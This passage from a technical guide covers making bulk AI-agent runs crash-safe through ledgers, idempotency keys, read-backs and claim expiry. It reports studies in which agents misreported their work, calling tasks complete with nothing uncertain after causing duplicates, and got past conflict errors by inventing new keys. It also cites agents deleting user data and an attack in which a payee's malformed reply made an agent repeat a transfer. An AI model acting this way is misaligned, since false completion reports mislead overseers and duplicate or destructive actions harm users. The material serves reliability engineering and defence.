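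Veresov and colleagues also prove that, in their formal model of Flink, the output after a failure is always one that a run without failures could have produced. The proof assumes that messages arrive in order and that failed processes recover. It covers only the model, so Flink's code could still contain errors.

### Where exactly-once stops

Suppose Flink counts the notices per country and takes a snapshot after supplier 600. It crashes at supplier 612, reloads the counts for the first 600 suppliers and resumes from supplier 601, so the final counts are correct. But if the same program also sends the emails, suppliers 601 to 611 each get a second notice, because restoring the snapshot doesn't unsend the emails.

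Apache Flink's *Fault Tolerance via State Snapshots* applies "exactly-once" only to the state that Flink manages. Each record affects that state once, even if Flink processes the record several times. Akidau and colleagues write that MillWheel's guarantee "does not extend to external systems". *Exactly-Once Semantics Are Possible*, from Confluent, which helps develop Kafka, likewise excludes calls to remote services from Kafka's guarantee.

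Flink can extend the guarantee to an outside system only if it can replay the input and the output system is either transactional or idempotent. A transactional output system usually works by two-phase commit. It first stores the output provisionally and confirms that it can make the output final, then makes it final only after receiving a signal that everything else has succeeded. According to Apache Flink (2018), version 1.4, released in December 2017, added a ready-made component for two-phase commit that works with Kafka and other systems.

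Many outside systems don't support two-phase commit, so Kafka's documentation recommends the simpler method of storing the position in the same place as the output where possible. An ordinary mail service supports neither method, so the guarantee still depends on an idempotency key.

Exactly-once also has a looser meaning when a repeated step can produce a different result. In Confluent's example, a program has a running total of 31 and adds a new value of 2 only if an outside service approves. The service may change its answer between two attempts, so either 31 or 33 is a correct total. By the same reasoning, either of two drafts for supplier 612 would be a correct result, regardless of its quality, but sending both would not.

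### Files and database rows

Many bulk tasks produce only files or database rows, and then an agent can get the full guarantee. Suppose the company first wants a summary of the payment terms in each contract. If the summaries and the ledger are in the same SQLite database, the program can save both in one transaction:

```
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO summaries (id, terms)
  VALUES ('S-0612', 'Payment within 60 days');
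UPDATE ledger SET state = 'done', evidence = 'summaries:S-0612'
  WHERE id = 'S-0612';
COMMIT;
```

Both changes take effect at the commit, so a crash leaves either both or neither. The program should call the model before it begins the transaction, because a transaction left open during the call could block the other workers for 20 seconds.

If the database cancels the transaction, the agent's context may still contain its statement that supplier 612 is finished. Kafka has a milder version of this problem, because a program that keeps running after a cancelled transaction must itself move back to the saved position. The agent should therefore get its next item from the ledger, never from the conversation.

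With JSON lines, the program can put a short result on the same line as the state. If a crash cuts the line off, the result and the entry are both incomplete, and the agent repeats the item.

Longer results usually go into separate files, which can't share a transaction with the ledger. The program should therefore save the file before recording the item, so that a crash between the two steps causes a repeat rather than a missing file. The repeat is harmless if the file name comes from the item's ID, because the new file replaces the old one. Confluent's *Kafka Message Delivery Guarantees* gives the same advice for records, where a second copy with the same primary key overwrites the first.

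| What the agent does | Effect of a repeat |
|---|---|
| Saves a file called S-0612.md | Replaces the first file |
| Saves a file named after the current time | Leaves two files |
| Adds a paragraph to a shared report | Leaves two paragraphs |
| Inserts a database row, or updates it if the ID exists | Replaces the first row |
| Adds the contract's value to a running total | Counts the value twice |

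The program can avoid the last problem by storing one value per supplier and calculating the total at the end. For a shared report, the agent can save one file per supplier and have a program combine them.

Overwriting doesn't always remove everything from the first attempt. If the agent writes a summary and a list of annexes the first time but only a summary the second time, the old list remains. Keeping all of an item's files in one folder, and emptying it before repeating the item, prevents this. Someone may also have read the first summary and not know that it has changed.

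If a worker freezes while processing supplier 612 and another takes over, the first may later resume and overwrite the newer result. MillWheel prevents this by attaching a token to every write and rejecting writes whose token is no longer valid. In the SQLite version, each claim can write a unique number to the ledger row, and the transaction can save the result only if the row still has that number.

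### How often to record

A program can reduce the number of writes by recording items in batches. After a crash, it repeats every item it finished since the last entry. With batches of 25, it repeats 0 to 24 items, or 12 on average. The table assumes 20 seconds per item, four crashes and a program that records each batch after doing it.

| Items per entry | Finished items repeated per crash, on average | Repeated in four crashes | Time lost on them |
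|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 2 min 40 s |
| 25 | 12 | 48 | 16 min |
| 100 | 49.5 | 198 | 1 h 6 min |

The item that the agent is working on when it crashes adds to this. With one entry per item, only that item can be in doubt if there is one worker, and up to five items can be if there are five. Recording a batch in advance is no better, because the agent then skips an average of 13 items after a crash, including the unfinished one.

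If the model keeps the ledger itself and records items only at the end of a batch, compaction or a context reset can also make it lose the entries it hasn't written yet.

Engineers who run long computations often choose the interval between checkpoints with a formula called Young's approximation. Let C be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, M the average time between failures, and T the interval. Saving takes up a share C/T of the working time. Each failure destroys half an interval of work on average, so repeating it takes up a share T/(2M). The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

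T = √(2 × C × M)

Kafka's documentation gives the wait for a durable write as around 10 milliseconds, and a write to a local disk often takes about as long. With C = 0.01 seconds and a failure every hour (M = 3,600 seconds), the best interval is about 8.5 seconds. That is less than the 20 seconds one supplier takes, so the program should record every supplier. Even with only one failure in the whole run of 6 hours 40 minutes, the best interval would be 22 seconds, about the time one supplier takes.

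The three entries per supplier in the loop above would take about 35 seconds over the whole run. Stream processing systems have more reason to write less often, because they handle each record in milliseconds. Confluent measured 15% to 30% lower throughput when a Kafka program committed every 100 milliseconds, but no loss with larger messages when it committed every 30 seconds. Still, Akidau and colleagues report that MillWheel's users commonly save after every record or at least once a second.

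The 10 milliseconds have to include the time to get the entry onto the disk. An operating system usually holds new data in memory before writing it to disk, and data in memory survives a crash of the program but not a power cut. SQLite waits for the disk by default, but a program that writes JSON lines has to request that wait after each entry.

Recording takes longer if the model writes each entry through a separate tool call. If each call takes 3 seconds, the formula gives an interval of 147 seconds between recordings, or about seven suppliers. This would be reasonable for product tags, since a crash would make the agent repeat three finished items on average and waste a minute.

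Using the formula for emails would be a mistake, because it minimises lost time and ignores the harm of repeated actions. It counts a second notice to a supplier as 20 wasted seconds, and would count a second payment the same way. Accounting for that harm always shortens the interval between entries. But even with an entry for every item, an interruption can leave it unclear whether the item in progress was completed.

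## Items that send, charge or create something

The ledger is on the company's own computer and the email leaves through the mail service, so no transaction covers both. After a crash during sending, the ledger doesn't show whether the email to supplier 612 went out. The same can happen with a card charge, a support ticket or a new user account. Only the service has a record of what happened, so it has to either recognise a repeated request from its idempotency key or offer a read-back, which is a way to look up whether an action took effect.

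### Saving the key before acting

With a service that accepts keys, the program takes four steps for each supplier:

1. It writes its intention to the ledger: the finished text, the key and the time, with the state "in doubt".
2. It sends the email with that key.
3. It stores the message ID from the reply as a receipt.
4. It marks the supplier "done".

The last two steps can share one write. In the program's loop, the sending part becomes:

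```
    key = run_id + "." + supplier.id + ".notice"
    ledger.set(supplier.id, "in doubt", draft, key, now())
    receipt = mail.send(supplier.email, draft, key)
    ledger.set(supplier.id, "done", receipt.message_id)
```

After a crash during sending, the program reads the saved text and key and makes the same request again. According to *Idempotent Requests* from AgentMail, an email service for agents, if the first request succeeded, the service does not send the email again. It returns the original message ID, so the retry also recovers the ID lost in the crash.

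The program has to send the key with the first attempt too. If it adds the key only when retrying, the service has no earlier key to compare it with.

Some services return an error when a request is repeated. AWS's *Idempotency and retries*, a guide to Amazon's tools for resumable programs, recommends treating a duplicate-request error as success, because the first attempt has usually worked. AgentMail's *How do I prevent duplicate sends?* describes an error, 409, that should not be treated as success, because it means either that the first request is still in progress or that the new request has different content. The program should wait and repeat the request if the first is still in progress, or go back to the text it saved if the content differs.

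### What the key should contain

A key for one notice could be `terms-2026.S-0612.notice`. Including the run's name lets the company write to the same supplier again next year, the supplier number identifies the item, and the action distinguishes the notice from a later correction. The key should leave out anything that might change between two attempts, including the version of the instructions. If the key included the version and the user changed the wording between attempts, a retry of the same notice would look like a new email.

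| Contents of the key | Result when the agent retries |
|---|---|
| Random number, new at each attempt | New key, so a second notice |
| Random number, saved before the first attempt | Same key |
| Hash of the email's text | New key if the model has reworded the text |
| Supplier number and current hour | New key if the retry comes in the next hour |
| Supplier number alone | Same key, but it also blocks a later correction |
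| Run, item and action | Same key |

A random key that the program saves before sending the request works as well as a derived one, unless someone restores an old copy of the ledger. The random key is then gone, but the program can calculate the derived one again. Supplier numbers are better than email addresses in keys, because *Idempotent requests*, from the payment company Stripe, advises against including personal data.

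Some published formulas for idempotency keys don't suit agents. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* rightly warns against keys made at retry time, but recommends a hash that includes the request body, so the key changes if the model redrafts the notice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) combines the agent's ID, the action, the content and a time period, and all but the action can differ after a restart.

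*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a better design, where each tool specifies which fields form its key. A mail tool could use the supplier number and ignore the text. But a task may need the same call twice. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* calculated from its recorded runs that keys made from the content of calls would have caught every harmful call in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries. In 30 episodes, they would also have matched calls the task required, such as putting a product back in a shopping cart after emptying it. A key based on a planned action in the ledger avoids this, because each intended action has its own name.

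### When the model writes the key or rewords the request

Models do not reliably reuse a key. In a 17-episode pilot for *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, a small model had to label its own operations and gave repeated operations new labels. The researchers then set the labels for the earlier calls themselves. Three repeats produced a conflict error, and each time the model got past it by inventing another label. The pilot covered one model and one prompt, but the paper also cites an experiment called Rubicon, in which agents generated new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries.

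*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can cost money. A user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random reference number and makes the transfer. Bob controls the service that confirms receipts, and it returns a malformed answer that crashes the agent. The harness restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer, so it repeats the transfer with a new reference number. The bank recognises duplicates only by that number, so Bob gets $1,000 in total.

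The researchers tested this with Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. A second transfer occurred in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten trials without a restore. They argue that setting the model to its least random mode does not protect against this, because rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output.

A duplicate check can therefore fail when the model rewrites a request, at least if the model also writes the part that the service compares. Changing the wording but keeping the same key is less dangerous, because Stripe and AgentMail both reject a previously used key with different content, so no second charge or email goes out. The risk is that the model responds to the error by retrying with a new key, as in the pilot. The mail tool should therefore attach the key and resend the saved draft itself, without asking the model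 for either.

The experiment is small, and it didn't test a key kept outside the restored state. Zheng and colleagues propose a log of irreversible calls and a second model that judges whether a new call repeats an old one, but they haven't built it. For suppliers, the agent can check for a repeat by looking up the number in the ledger, without a second model. The ledger must stay out of the checkpoint, though, or a restore will rewind it along with the agent.

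A tool can also omit a protection that the service offers. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined a checkout protocol whose web interface requires a key. The version for agents, which uses the common tool standard MCP, makes the key optional, and the researchers constructed a valid purchase request without it.

### How long a service keeps a key

Services delete keys after a while, and a retry after that counts as a new request. Chargebee, a billing service, keeps keys for 30 minutes, according to its *Idempotent requests*. Nylas, which sends email through a customer's existing mailbox, keeps them for one hour, and AgentMail keeps them for 24 hours after the email goes out. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* lists a lifetime of at least 24 hours, or 30 days in the newer version of its API.

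The call for supplier 140 timed out 47 minutes into the run. If the program left the retry until the end of the run, it would come almost six hours later. An AgentMail key would still work then, but a Nylas key would have expired, so the supplier could get a second notice even if the program did everything else correctly.

Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, studied this error in payment systems. In one of his examples, a payment can be 1.54 hours old when the system processes it again after a 45-minute outage, partly because the system first has to clear the backlog. That is safe if the key lasts 24 hours, but not if it lasts only one. Sharma also killed a real payment process just after a charge and restarted it after a simulated provider had deleted the key. The provider charged the same order twice under the same key, but only once when it kept its keys.

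A bulk run needs only a simple version of this calculation. The ledger records when the first attempt was made, so before retrying, the program can compare the time since then with the key's lifetime. Once the key is too old, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one. The user should look up the original charge instead.

Services may store errors under a key as well. If a Stripe charge returns error 500, the outcome is unknown and repeating the request returns the same stored error, so the program has to look up the charge. Nylas even stores refusals for sending too fast, so retrying with the same key returns the old refusal. After a definite rejection, the program needs a new key, which it can make by adding ".2" to the old one, but it must never do this after a timeout.

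Nylas also doesn't pass its keys on to Google or Microsoft, whose servers deliver the email, so the key protects only the connection between the company and Nylas.

### How LIMBO tests agents after a failed call

Many services accept no keys, so the agent has to check whether an action already went through before retrying it. The largest test of this approach is LIMBO, a benchmark from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) that simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Only two of the services' eleven kinds of repeatable write accept a key. The mail service accepts none, and a sent message can take two minutes to appear in its Sent folder.

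The agents worked on twelve task templates, such as billing two or three customers and notifying the finance department. In most episodes, one call failed in one of twelve ways. Li tied the failure to a particular call so that every model faced the same failure. A program then counted the effects in a complete record of what the services had done. A double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent refunded it.

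Li ran 25,930 episodes, testing nine models in a minimal harness and some of them in three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI). Every task ended with an instruction to do each action exactly once. The table shows how often agents caused a duplicate in the minimal harness. The six frontier models include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the two weaker ones are GPT-5.4 mini and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

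| What happened to the call | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| It worked, but the reply was lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| It worked, but the service returned an error | 8% | 47% |
| It took effect 90 seconds later (late commit) | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models evidently don't treat a timeout as proof of failure. They first check whether the email was sent or the charge went through, and if it was, they move on. But this check fails with a late commit, where the action takes effect only after the agent has looked. The agent finds nothing and sends a second request. Among the frontier models, the rate of these duplicate requests ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

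All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services with a delayed read-back, and they waited for the documented delay, counting from the error. That wait is too short for the mail service. An email that goes out 90 seconds after the request may not appear in the Sent folder until 210 seconds after the request, so an agent that checks at 150 seconds still won't find it.

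Double delivery produces no error, so the agent has no reason to look for it. Eight of the nine models had a rate of 74% or 75%, which suggests that the rate mostly reflects how many of LIMBO's services lack keys. Only a key in the original request can prevent this kind of duplicate.

Li then changed the services so that every repeatable write accepted a key. Agents used the keys in 98% of episodes without a reminder, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. No duplicates occurred in the 432 cases where an agent reused the original key after a late commit. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, in one case by adding "-retry1".

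The harness made little difference. With the original services, the production harnesses had duplicate rates of 27% to 30%, compared with 26% for the minimal one. But when a layer below the model automatically retried failed calls, as many programming libraries do, the share of tasks completed without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%. Such retries should be off unless they reuse a key. Stripe's libraries can generate one, but a program that retries after a restart must have saved its key beforehand.

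In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain, so an agent's final message is not evidence that each supplier received only one notice.

### Why looking first is not enough

Li proves that no policy that relies only on checking whether an action took effect can guarantee that it happens exactly once if requests can take effect late, unless the delay has a known limit. An agent could face this problem if the notice to supplier 140 times out and the mail service doesn't accept idempotency keys.

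1. Either the request was lost for good, or it is waiting in a queue and will go out later.
2. Until it goes out, the Sent folder looks the same in both cases.
3. The agent can act only on what it sees, so up to that point it does the same thing in both cases.
4. If the request was lost, the supplier gets a notice only if the agent sends another. An agent that always finishes the job must therefore resend at some point, say within ten minutes.
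5. If the original is still in the queue after those ten minutes, the agent has already resent the notice, and the supplier gets two.

This can still happen after a longer wait, but only if the delay is longer too. If the service guarantees that it drops any request after five minutes, the agent can wait those five minutes plus the two minutes that the Sent folder may lag, and then rely on what the folder shows. Few services document such a limit.

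An idempotency key lets the agent retry a request without knowing whether the original took effect. Every attempt carries the same key, so the service carries out at most one of them, and the agent keeps retrying until it gets a reply, so at least one takes effect. This assumes that the service never deletes the key. If it deletes keys after an hour, a request delayed for longer than that can still cause a duplicate.

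A smaller experiment by Mansoor and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They put a layer around an agent's tools. When a call's outcome was unclear, the layer looked up the result before repeating the call. At the highest fault rate, the share of runs with duplicate messages fell from 72% to 20%. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because the comparison agent was told to retry without looking. In a separate test, agents that looked but never retried caused duplicates in about 20% of runs, and agents that looked and then retried did so in about 28%.

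### Waiting compared with keys

Li also measured how much waiting helps. The late action always took effect after 90 seconds in one set of episodes, and after anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours in another. Before any retry, the harness waited for a set time plus the read-back's known lag, then checked whether the action had taken effect. The table gives the share of tasks completed without a duplicate and the average simulated time per task.

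| Method | Delay of 90 seconds | Delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No special measures | 39%, 2.9 min | 34%, 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute | 43%, 3.2 min | 42%, 2.9 min |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99%, 3.8 min | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99%, 6.2 min | 67%, 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84%, 49.9 min |
| Keys on every write | 91%, 0.9 min | 92%, 0.9 min |
| Keys that the harness attaches | 93%, 1.5 min | 94%, 1.5 min |

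If the delay is short and known, waiting works even better than keys did when the agents used them. But waiting an hour still works worse than using a key, which takes no time, if the delay varies a lot.

Waiting delays a bulk run much less than it delayed these agents. In LIMBO the wait held up the whole task, but the supplier program can leave supplier 140 in doubt, continue with 141 and check the Sent folder at the end of the run. By then almost six hours have passed, three times the longest delay in Li's test, and the program has lost no working time. With short-lived keys, the program should not wait until the end of the run, because it has to retry before the key expires.

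The search must also be able to find the right email. Stripe recommends attaching your own identifier to each object. Similarly, the notice could have "S-0612" and the run's name in its subject line, so that the program doesn't mistake an older email to the same supplier for it. The program should also check the content, because an existing record may be incomplete.

An unreliable read-back can be worse than none. On LIMBO's services without a read-back, frontier models caused duplicates in 13% of the episodes in which the call had taken effect, compared with 28% to 31% on services that had one. Agents trusted the read-back when it was available, whereas they asked the simulated human operator in 87% of cases without one. When GPT-6 Sol was told that Li's harness would check before every retry, it asked the operator less often after a late commit (3% of episodes instead of 12%), and its duplicate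 rate in those episodes rose from 50% to 71%.

### How far the results carry over

LIMBO is a simulation, and its overall rates depend on how many of its services accept keys and how often each fault occurs. Real services may delay few requests, so the 56% figure can't be used to predict results for a real mail service. The difference between a lost reply and a late commit should still hold elsewhere, because it follows from the proof.

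The tasks are also much shorter than a bulk run. They come from only twelve templates, the longest has about ten writes, and the minimal harness allowed at most 40 tool calls. No episode included a context reset, so the agent always had a record of the failed call in its context. After a reset, it has one only if the ledger includes the failure. The 0.5% rate for frontier models after lost replies is therefore probably too low for a long run in which the model keeps its own record.

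Instructing the agent to act exactly once also reduced duplicates. When Li removed that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults the agent can resolve by looking, and from 58% to 71% for late commits. Li planned the main experiment in advance but added the comparisons with keys and waiting later, so those comparisons are more exploratory, although the differences are large.

### When to retry, wait or ask a person

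If the email is in the Sent folder, the notice has gone out, but if it isn't there, the agent can't conclude that the notice wasn't sent until every possible delay has passed. The right response to a timeout or crash therefore depends on what the service offers.

| The service offers | What the program does first | When it may retry | When to ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | Repeats the request with the same key and text | At once, until the key expires | The key has expired or the service returns a stored error, and a lookup doesn't settle it |
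| No keys, but an immediate read-back | Looks, and marks the item done if the action is there | After the longest possible delay, if a second look finds nothing | The delay has no known limit and a repeat would be costly |
| No keys, and a delayed read-back | Leaves the item in doubt and continues with others | After the longest possible delay plus the lag, if it finds nothing | Either time is unknown and a repeat would be costly |
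| Neither | Leaves the item in doubt | Only if a repeat is harmless | In all other cases |

Whether to repeat an action that may already have gone through depends on how much harm a duplicate would do. If the Sent folder shows no notice to supplier 140 after six hours, most companies would send another and accept a small risk of a duplicate. They shouldn't take that risk with a $40,000 payment. For actions without an idempotency key, AWS recommends setting the program never to retry automatically.

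Asking a person need not take long. After the crash at supplier 612, only two of the 1,200 suppliers are in doubt, and someone can check both in a few minutes by asking the mail provider or phoning the suppliers.

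## Restarting a run, step by step

After the crash at supplier 612, the last step in the procedure below is to start the program again and let it take the next pending supplier. The checks before the restart take a minute or two, and a program can make nearly all of them without a model.

| Step | Reason | Sign that someone skipped it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that no earlier process is still working | Two processes would go through the same list | Notices go out that the new process didn't send |
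| 2. Load the manifest and ledger, and check that they belong to this run | The program may have found an old ledger, or none | The run ends at once, or begins again at supplier 1 |
| 3. Compare recent entries with the actual outputs | A crash can leave entries without results and results without entries | The mail service has no message under an ID in the ledger |
| 4. Turn stale claims into items in doubt | Nobody is working on these items, but their notices may have gone out | Rows stay "claimed" for hours |
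| 5. Settle the items in doubt or set them aside | A blind retry may repeat the action | Suppliers complain of two notices |
| 6. Check whether the instructions have changed | Finished items may follow an old version | Suppliers have different wordings, and nobody decided that they should |
| 7. Take the next pending items from the ledger | The conversation may be out of date | The number of attempts rises for finished items |

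### Stopping the old run and finding the right ledger

Part of a run can keep going after a crash. The agent may have started a background script that keeps sending notices after the session ends, or a scheduler may already have restarted the run. The ledger should store the ID of the working process so the restarted agent can check whether that process is still running.

A lock is safer than a recorded process ID, because operating systems reuse IDs. The operating system releases a lock when the last process holding it exits, whereas a file that marks the run as "in progress" survives a crash. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes an agent system whose workers inherit the lock from the program that launched them, so a second launch still fails if that program dies and a worker survives. A run that can move between computers needs its lock in a shared database,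 because a local lock doesn't reveal a process on another machine.

Zhao and Zhao tested their recovery process by killing one worker while it waited for a reply. The system confirmed that the worker had exited, resumed the task under a new request number, and rejected a reply with the old number. They killed the worker before any outside action occurred, so the test doesn't cover a crash during sending.

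Next, the program checks that the manifest and the ledger have the same run name and the same 1,200 IDs. It must never create a ledger during a restart; only a separate command for new runs should be able to do that. Otherwise, if someone restarts the program from the wrong folder, it will find no ledger, create an empty one, treat every supplier as pending, and send at least 593 notices again.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports a similar mix-up in its author's own system, where a controller gave several agents the wrong starting version of the code. The repaired system continues if the starting version is right. If the version is wrong and the working copy contains no work, the system rebuilds the copy. If the copy contains work that can't be moved safely, the system stops with a visible error. A program that has the wrong ledger should always stop, since it can't take back an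 email it has sent.

The same monograph recommends that a resumed agent inspect the actual code before relying on its task list. The supplier program can similarly look up the message IDs of the last 25 suppliers marked "done". The latest entries are the most likely to be wrong after a crash, so the program needs to look further back only if one of them doesn't match. It should also search the Sent folder for notices from this run whose rows are not yet marked "done", since the first check would miss them.

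### What to do with a claim that nobody is working on

Once the old process is gone, any claim it left behind is stale. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, distinguishes three cases after a crash. If the runtime had recorded no intention to act, nothing happened. If it had recorded the intention but can certify that the request was never sent, it can clear the record and start again. If the request may have been sent, the outcome is unknown, and neither a timeout nor the death of the process is evidence that the action didn't happen.

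A stale claim can go back to "pending" in the loop that writes "in doubt" just before sending. In a simpler ledger, where "claimed" covers both drafting and sending, a stale claim has to become "in doubt".

The program then settles each item in doubt with a key or a read-back, or sets it aside. *Nexus* (2026) describes a test of this situation in which an agent crashed just after an outside service completed the third of six stages. Without a journal of finished stages, the restarted agents repeated three stages per run, for a total of 18 over six runs. With a journal, an agent can reuse the recorded stages, and Nexus suspends any work whose outcome is unrecorded.

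Preventing repeated actions isn't enough to finish an interrupted run. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, studied 100 crashes that happened after an action but before the ledger entry. With a ledger and duplicate protection but no lookup after the restart, the system repeated none of the actions but left all 100 unresolved. The complete system first checked its own saved evidence and then queried the target, which could confirm the action, rule it out or leave it unknown. In a separate comparison, the complete system recovered in all 300 trials, while a version without the ledger recovered in 200 of 300.

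The target in Xu's experiment was a small database that Xu controlled, which is much easier to check than a mail provider, and the study is a single-author preprint about one system. But it does show a drawback of requiring evidence before marking anything as finished. When Xu made the writing of that evidence fail, 75 of 100 trials stayed unresolved. A supplier ledger that rejects "done" without a message ID will also leave some rows open, which is better than a false "done" as long as someone looks at the open rows.

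### When an item is only half finished

Some items need several actions. An agent may email a supplier, then crash before entering the new terms in the purchasing system. The ledger must record a separate state and separate evidence for each action, because otherwise the restarted agent can only repeat both or skip both.

An ordinary programming error can cause the same problem as a crash if it stops an agent's script after several changes. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* draws on recorded runs containing 1,897 pieces of code that failed after making at least one change. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and issued the earlier changes again. Of the 30 confirmed cases that led to harm, 20 involved duplicates, four deleted the user's data and six made a wrong new change, such as ordering the wrong product.

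In three cases the agent emptied a shopping cart that had existed before the run. A restarted agent might similarly delete "leftover" drafts or records to get a clean start. It should therefore have permission to read outputs and update ledger rows, but not to delete anything. Agents seldom repair such damage. Across the whole sample, including unconfirmed cases, 49 of 51 harmful continuations still had the fault at the end.

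### When the instructions have changed since the earlier items

The user may have stopped the run because the instructions were wrong. After the user fixes them, the ledger still accurately marks the earlier notices as done, but those notices have the old text.

Some systems recover by replaying recorded results. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (Jiang, Pan and Wu, 2026) points out that these systems match a finished call by its position in the sequence and don't compare its inputs. If a model corrects the prompt for an image that has already been generated, the system returns the old image and the run appears to succeed.

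Their remedy is to store a hash of each call's inputs and compare it at the restart:

- If the call is finished and its inputs are the same, the system returns the saved result.
- If the call is finished but its inputs have changed, the system stops.
- If the call is new, the system carries it out.

The system also lists finished calls that the new version no longer uses. In tests, 22 corrected workflows reused 258 finished calls without repeating any. In another test, which produced six images in parallel, the system made seven paid calls instead of the twelve that starting over would have required.

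If each row of a supplier ledger includes a version number, the program can make the same comparison. It should stop if the current version differs from the one in the latest rows and nobody has recorded a decision about the change. That decision depends on what changed. Better wording can apply to only the remaining suppliers, but if a date was wrong, everyone notified so far needs a correction. If the user excludes more suppliers, the program marks those still pending as "skipped" and lists those already notified.

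Corrections need their own rows, such as `terms-2026.S-0212.correction`. Setting the old rows back to "pending" would erase the evidence that the first notice went out, and after another crash nobody could tell which suppliers had received which text.

### One restart of the supplier run

The supplier ledger in this example uses one "claimed" entry to cover both drafting and sending. The mail service doesn't accept idempotency keys. It can look up a message by its ID immediately, but a new message takes up to 15 minutes to appear in a search. Starting with supplier 401, the notices follow version 2 of the instructions, which added a phone number for questions.

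| ID | At the crash, 12:24 | After the restart, 12:31 | After the end of the run, 15:50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-0140 | In doubt, 1 attempt, timed out | In doubt, 1 attempt, timed out | Done, 2 attempts, m-49201 |
| S-0598 | Failed, 1 attempt, address rejected | Failed, 1 attempt, address rejected | Failed, 1 attempt, purchasing is looking for a new address |
| S-0611 | Done, 1 attempt, m-48610 | Done, 1 attempt, m-48610 | Done, 1 attempt, m-48610 |
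| S-0612 | Claimed by process 4127 until 12:26, 1 attempt | In doubt, 1 attempt, crashed during sending | Done, 1 attempt, m-48611 |
| S-0613 | Pending | Pending | Done, 1 attempt, m-48612 |

At 12:31 the program acquires the lock and confirms that process 4127 no longer exists. The manifest and ledger are both called terms-2026 and have the same 1,200 IDs. The mail service finds all 25 of the latest message IDs, up to m-48610.

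The claim on supplier 612 is stale, so the program changes it to "in doubt", which leaves two suppliers in doubt and none claimed. A search for "S-0612" finds nothing, but only seven minutes have passed since the crash. The search for "S-0140" finds nothing either. The program sets both suppliers aside.

The instructions are still at version 2. When the user added the phone number, they recorded that the first 400 suppliers don't need a correction, so the program doesn't need to ask the user anything. It takes the next 25 pending suppliers, beginning with S-0613.

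At 15:50, with no suppliers pending, the program searches again. This time it finds the notice to supplier 612, so it stores the message ID and marks the row "done". Retrying at 12:31 would have sent a second copy. Six hours after the timeout, there is still no notice to supplier 140, and the user accepts the small remaining risk of a duplicate. The program sends supplier 140 the saved draft instead of asking the model for a new one.

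### Claims that expire while a worker is still busy

With several workers, one can crash while the others continue. Stopping the whole run each time would be wasteful, so each claim has an expiry time. A worker makes a claim with a single conditional change to the database:

```
UPDATE ledger
SET state = 'claimed', worker = 'A',
    claim_no = claim_no + 1,
    attempts = attempts + 1, until = '12:41:40'
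WHERE id = 'S-0700' AND state = 'pending';
```

If the database reports one changed row, the worker has claimed the supplier. If it reports none, another worker claimed it first. This prevents the simultaneous starts that made several agent frameworks repeat a step in Khan's tests.

*A Scalable Pipeline for LLM-Teacher Distillation Labeling* (Yenugula, 2026) uses such claims to share a large labelling job among workers. A regular sweep returns expired claims to the list. Yenugula sets the expiry time at roughly five times the expected duration of a task, which would be 100 seconds for a supplier. With a shorter time, more slow workers lose their claims and others repeat their work, while a longer time delays recovery after a crash.

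In one test, Yenugula killed two of four workers after 300 milliseconds. The system still completed all 2,000 tasks, whereas a version with a fixed list for each worker and no sweep lost 953. The sweep of expired claims can explain at most two of those tasks, because each dead worker had claimed at most one. The rest were waiting in the dead workers' lists, and the surviving workers could take them over only in the first version. With a shared ledger, surviving workers can take over waiting tasks from the start.

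Expiry causes trouble when a worker is slow and not dead. Suppose again that "claimed" covers both drafting and sending, and that expired claims return to the list:

| Time | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| 12:40:00 | Claims supplier 700 until 12:41:40 | |
| 12:40:15 | Freezes just before sending | |
| 12:41:45 | | Claims supplier 700 after the first claim expires |
| 12:42:05 | | Sends a notice |
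| 12:42:10 | Resumes and sends its own notice | |

For labels, this only wastes some computing time, because the database can reject worker A's late result. But it must check the claim number. If it only checks whether the row is "claimed", it may accept the late result, because worker B has claimed the row again. For emails, the database can also reject the late entry, but the email has already been sent.

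*LeaseGuard* (2026), a study of agents with far-reaching permissions, points out that an expired claim doesn't prove that its holder has stopped. When its system relied on expiry alone, one task could displace another that was still healthy. MillWheel's tokens block outdated workers, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* stresses that the target must make this kind of check, because a paused worker doesn't detect that it has lost its claim. But outside services don't check a company's claim numbers, as Zhao and Zhao acknowledge for the chat services their system uses.

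Writing a separate "in doubt" entry before sending closes the gap from the company's side. Worker A may write this entry only if the row still has A's claim number, and may send only after the write succeeds. If A freezes before writing, the claim expires, B takes over, and A's write fails when A resumes. If A freezes after writing, B leaves the row alone because it is marked in doubt. Whoever settles that row later must first confirm that A has exited, or A could still send its notice after they have checked for it.

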